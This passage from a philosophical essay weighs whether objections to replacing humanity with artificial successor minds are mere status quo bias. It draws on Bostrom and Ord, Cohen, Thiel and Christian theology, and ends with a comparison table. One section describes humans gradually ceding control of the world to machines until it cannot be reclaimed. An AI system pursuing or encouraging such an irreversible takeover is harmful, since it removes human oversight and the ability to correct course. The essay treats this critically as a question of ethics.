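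The cause of a belief sometimes matters. If the man doubts the bridge only because he is afraid, and he would be just as afraid on a sound one, his fear is no evidence that the bridge is unsafe. The same goes for anyone whose whole case against successors is that the idea feels wrong. But knowing why someone holds a belief does not weaken an argument that other people can check, such as O'Donovan's claim that one creature's will is not a proper law for another, which people can weigh in the same way whether or not they are afraid.

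Successionists' beliefs have psychological causes too. Bostrom and Ord admit that their opponents could accuse them of a bias in favour of the new. An engineer who has spent thirty years on thinking machines has a strong motive to believe that they will be worthy heirs. In the seventh study in the table, people who had just recalled an instance of someone playing God became slightly more tolerant of it. Laboratory staff who work on new kinds of mind every day may likewise be at ease with the project partly because it is familiar.

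### A faith that calls the world fallen

Christians have an obvious reply to the charge that they are defending the status quo. They believe that the present world is fallen, that death is an enemy, and that God will make a new heaven and a new earth. Those who pray every day for God's kingdom to come are asking for the present order to end. In Mary's song in Luke's Gospel, God pulls the powerful from their thrones and fills the hungry with good things.

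Kahane does not share these objections, but his argument gives them some support. He argues that it makes sense to treat "Promethean" ambition as a vice only if the universe has an order in which human beings have an assigned place. He thinks there is no such order, and that worrying about offending it is "servile superstition". If there were one, he says, perhaps it would be wrong to trespass. So a believer who objects to successors may be reasoning from a belief about God, and the way to answer her is to dispute that belief. An unbeliever who uses the same language has only an attachment to the status quo to support it.

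But the reply proves less than believers might like, because they have often mistaken the present arrangement for God's order. In 1848, Cecil Frances Alexander published the hymn "All Things Bright and Beautiful". One verse, which most hymnbooks now leave out, teaches children that God made the rich man in his castle and the poor man at his gate and set their stations in life. Alexander firmly believed in the Fall and the new creation, but believing that the world is fallen doesn't tell us which parts of it are. A critic of successors needs to show that God intends human beings to be supreme over other minds, and that this supremacy isn't one of the arrangements he might be about to overturn.

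### Thiel's charge against his fellow believers

The same accusation comes from within Christianity. In *Against Edenism* (First Things, 2015), the technology investor Peter Thiel pointed out that the Bible begins in a garden and ends in a city, "but to Eden there will be no returning". He wrote that the planet could comfortably support about ten million people in Neolithic times, but that ten billion will need very advanced technology. Without technological progress, he argued, one person can gain only if another loses. He thinks distrust of science now unites the Christian right and the Hollywood left, and he cites, as an example, the objection that radical life extension is against God's will.

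Thiel then argues from the Bible that Christians should expect chance and nature to be mastered, and should be open to the idea that God works through human beings in building his kingdom now. God begins by bringing order out of chaos and gathering the waters so that dry land appears, and in the Book of Revelation the sea, which stands for chaos, no longer exists. Thiel also speaks well of Goethe's Faust, whose last great project was to reclaim land from the sea. He would rather ally himself with atheists who are optimistic about science than with atheists who accept nature as it is. In a later conversation reported by The American Conservative, he added that people who lose faith in the purpose of science and technology won't go back to medieval belief but will "become fully epicurean".

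Thiel's charge of Edenism is a good one against anyone who treats a simpler past as holy, but it is not clear who does. Leo's model is the rebuilding of a city wall, and the Commission calls the desire to surpass oneself part of human nature. Thiel also gives little attention to a detail in the verse he quotes. The holy city in Revelation comes down from heaven and is not built by anyone on earth, unlike the city and tower in Genesis. Thiel can reply that the kingdom is partly achievable now, and most Christians would agree, but they would still want to know which part people can achieve.

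Thiel's essay defends technology, not succession. He objects to life without progress because people would be poor and in bitter conflict. He looks forward to a city of people, and its main attraction for them is that they no longer die. A Christian could therefore accept the whole essay and still condemn replacing humanity.

### Keeping things because they exist

The replies so far deny that the objection to succession is an attachment to existing things. G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher, thought that such an attachment could be reasonable. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping what has value even when something of greater value could replace it. He argued that we can value a thing for more than the amount of value in it, either as the particular valuable thing it is or because of its special relation to us.

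Pugh and colleagues illustrate the first with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have broken it up and used its unique marble for a statue of Eve that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. Cohen would say that he should leave the *David* alone. A bride's wedding dress illustrates the second, since a finer dress would be no substitute for the one she wore. Cohen applied both ideas to humanity, because human beings have a certain kind of value and also "are us". He would not even want to remove all our bad features, since a trait like envy is part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish.

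Jacob Nebel took the idea further in the journal *Ethics* in 2015, arguing that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. If existing things of value deserve some priority, a person who prefers them need not be making a mistake. This answers Bostrom and Ord, because their definition counts a preference as biased only if it is inappropriate. The philosopher Robert Adams had similarly suggested in 1979 that people may reasonably want humanity to continue even if a finer species could replace it.

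Cohen's view fits the case against replacement very well because it gives an unbeliever a reason to keep humanity even if successors would be better in every way. It is no objection to coexistence, since creating successors need not harm humanity if there are enough resources for both. The view has several weaknesses, most of which Pugh and colleagues pointed out when they considered it as an objection to enhancement.

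A duty to conserve existing things could cover the particular people alive now, but it is hard to see how it could require that there be more people in the future. Cohen's own example suggests a reply. He thought that All Souls, his Oxford college, should not change its identity in order to produce more research, and a college outlives its members. If humanity exists in the way a college does, people can conserve it only by having successors of their own kind.

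Cohen also accepted that a greater value can outweigh the bias, and he held that justice always does. Successionists promise an enormous gain. If they are right about its size, Cohen might have to accept their plan, though he would expect them to mourn what they destroy.

Change can also be a way of conserving, as when All Souls installed plumbing and remained All Souls. Pugh and colleagues argue that a drug to stop ageing might conserve what is valuable in a person, as masons conserve a building by replacing worn stone. Danaher (2016), in *An evaluative conservative case for biomedical enhancement*, goes further and gives priority to developing enhancements, arguing that we may need them to maintain our present balance of values. A conservative of Cohen's kind may therefore not object to people gradually changing themselves, which would make it hard for him to answer successionists like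 Moravec, who blur the line between producing a successor and becoming one.

Or the bias may really be about something else. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that someone who cares only about producing the most value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Pugh and colleagues observe that if Michelangelo had finished the Eve yesterday, few would mind his breaking it up today for something better. On this view, humanity's long history would give it a strong claim, but one to be weighed against whatever the successors would achieve. Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) argues that the reason to preserve something is the pain of severing an attachment to it. For humanity, that reason would weaken as fewer people remained to feel the pain, and would disappear once no one was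 left.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, consider the related strategy of resisting radical departures from human nature because it is *ours*, as parents may favour their own children. This reasoning is openly partial, and it may be enough for a human being deciding what to do. But it would not persuade anyone who was not human, and a successor could favour its own kind on the same ground.

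Cohen's rule does not meet the first condition for a principled objection, because it is based on how things now stand. If artificial minds had ruled the earth for ages and someone proposed to replace them with human beings, the rule would protect the artificial minds. That doesn't make it a bias in Bostrom and Ord's sense, since Cohen gives a reason for it and applies it evenly. But the rule can support only the claim that we should not bring about a world without humans, not the claim that such a world would be worse.

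### Steps that nobody can take back

Bostrom and Ord designed their tests for quantities that can go up or down a little. They use height as an example where keeping the status quo may be better. If everyone grew four inches taller, people would have to alter clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so they might reasonably prefer to stay as they are. If they grew taller anyway and regretted it, later generations could be shorter again.

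The reversal test does not fit the replacement of humanity, because humanity either continues or does not. There is no opposite change to ask about, and there are no neighbouring values to compare. The test relies on it being a coincidence if we are already at one of the rare best points, and that coincidence doesn't arise when there are only two possibilities. Nor could anyone undo the change, because the people who might have regretted it would be gone.

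A successionist could treat the question as a matter of degree and ask what share of the world's decisions machines should make. Each small increase might look sensible, and at each stage anyone who objected would have to explain why the present share was exactly right. Bostrom and Ord suggest something similar for intelligence. They imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are today, and ask at which point anyone should have stopped.

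If human beings keep handing over control of the world, there is a step after which they could no longer take it back. There may be no such step in increasing intelligence. The step might be no larger than the ones before it, and nobody might notice it at the time. Someone who refused to go further because she thought it was near would be claiming only that she wanted to be able to change her mind, not that the present division of control was ideal.

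The reason to hold back is strongest when a step is irreversible, its results are very uncertain and waiting does little harm. Irreversibility alone isn't enough, since having a child is irreversible, and so would be the end of smallpox if the last laboratory samples were destroyed. Successionists would dispute that waiting does little harm, and they would be right if a superior mind could cure the diseases that kill people every day. But that is an argument for building a mind to cure people rather than replace them, because they would have to survive to benefit.

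### The objections compared

The table applies the three conditions to the main objections. A "yes" in the first column means that the objection's ground does not depend on how things are now. A "yes" in the second means that the objection separates forbidden cases from permitted ones, and a "yes" in the third means that it would still hold from a different starting point.

| Objection | Independent of the present? | Separates cases? | Holds from another start? | Main difficulty |
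|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans must remain the most capable beings | No | Yes | No | Believers in angels already reject it |
| God has reserved the making of minds | Yes | Only with a further rule | Yes | Hume's dilemma |
| The makers don't know enough | Yes | Yes, if it weighs the risks | Yes | Lapses if they learn enough |
| The makers have no authority to decide for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | A fair vote might supply it |
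| The makers want mastery | Yes | Yes, by motive | Yes | Others may build from better motives |
| The project erases the line between persons and things | No | Yes | No | The line is a convention |
| One power imposes its order on everyone (Babel) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allows many different successors |
| People matter less than the project (Babel) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allows a project that harms nobody |
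| The maker abandons the creature (Frankenstein) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allows makers who take care |
| Nobody should manufacture a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doesn't apply if machines are not persons |
| The makers dictate what later minds will want (Lewis) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allows makers who pass on a standard that binds them too |
| Idolatry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Concerns trust and worship, not making |
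| Mortality is good for us | Partly | Not for small extensions of life | Partly | Concerns humans, not machines |
| Humanity has a duty to continue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its premises are hard to prove to an unbeliever |
| Existing things of value have priority (Cohen) | No | Yes | Only for whoever is there | A greater value can outweigh it |

Three yeses do not show that an objection is correct, since Massey's objection to inoculation would also have received them. They mean that the charge of status quo bias is the wrong reply, and that anyone who rejects the objection has to attack its premises, as the Mathers could have attacked Massey's.

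The answer for mortality is "partly" because Ambrose's and Kass's cases differ. Ambrose valued death because it puts an end to wickedness. That reason does not depend on how long people now live, and he would have held to it even if people lived a thousand years. Kass's idea of a natural lifespan does seem to depend on the lifespan he knew. He would pass the test more easily if he claimed only that a human life should end, but he would then have to let doctors keep extending lives.
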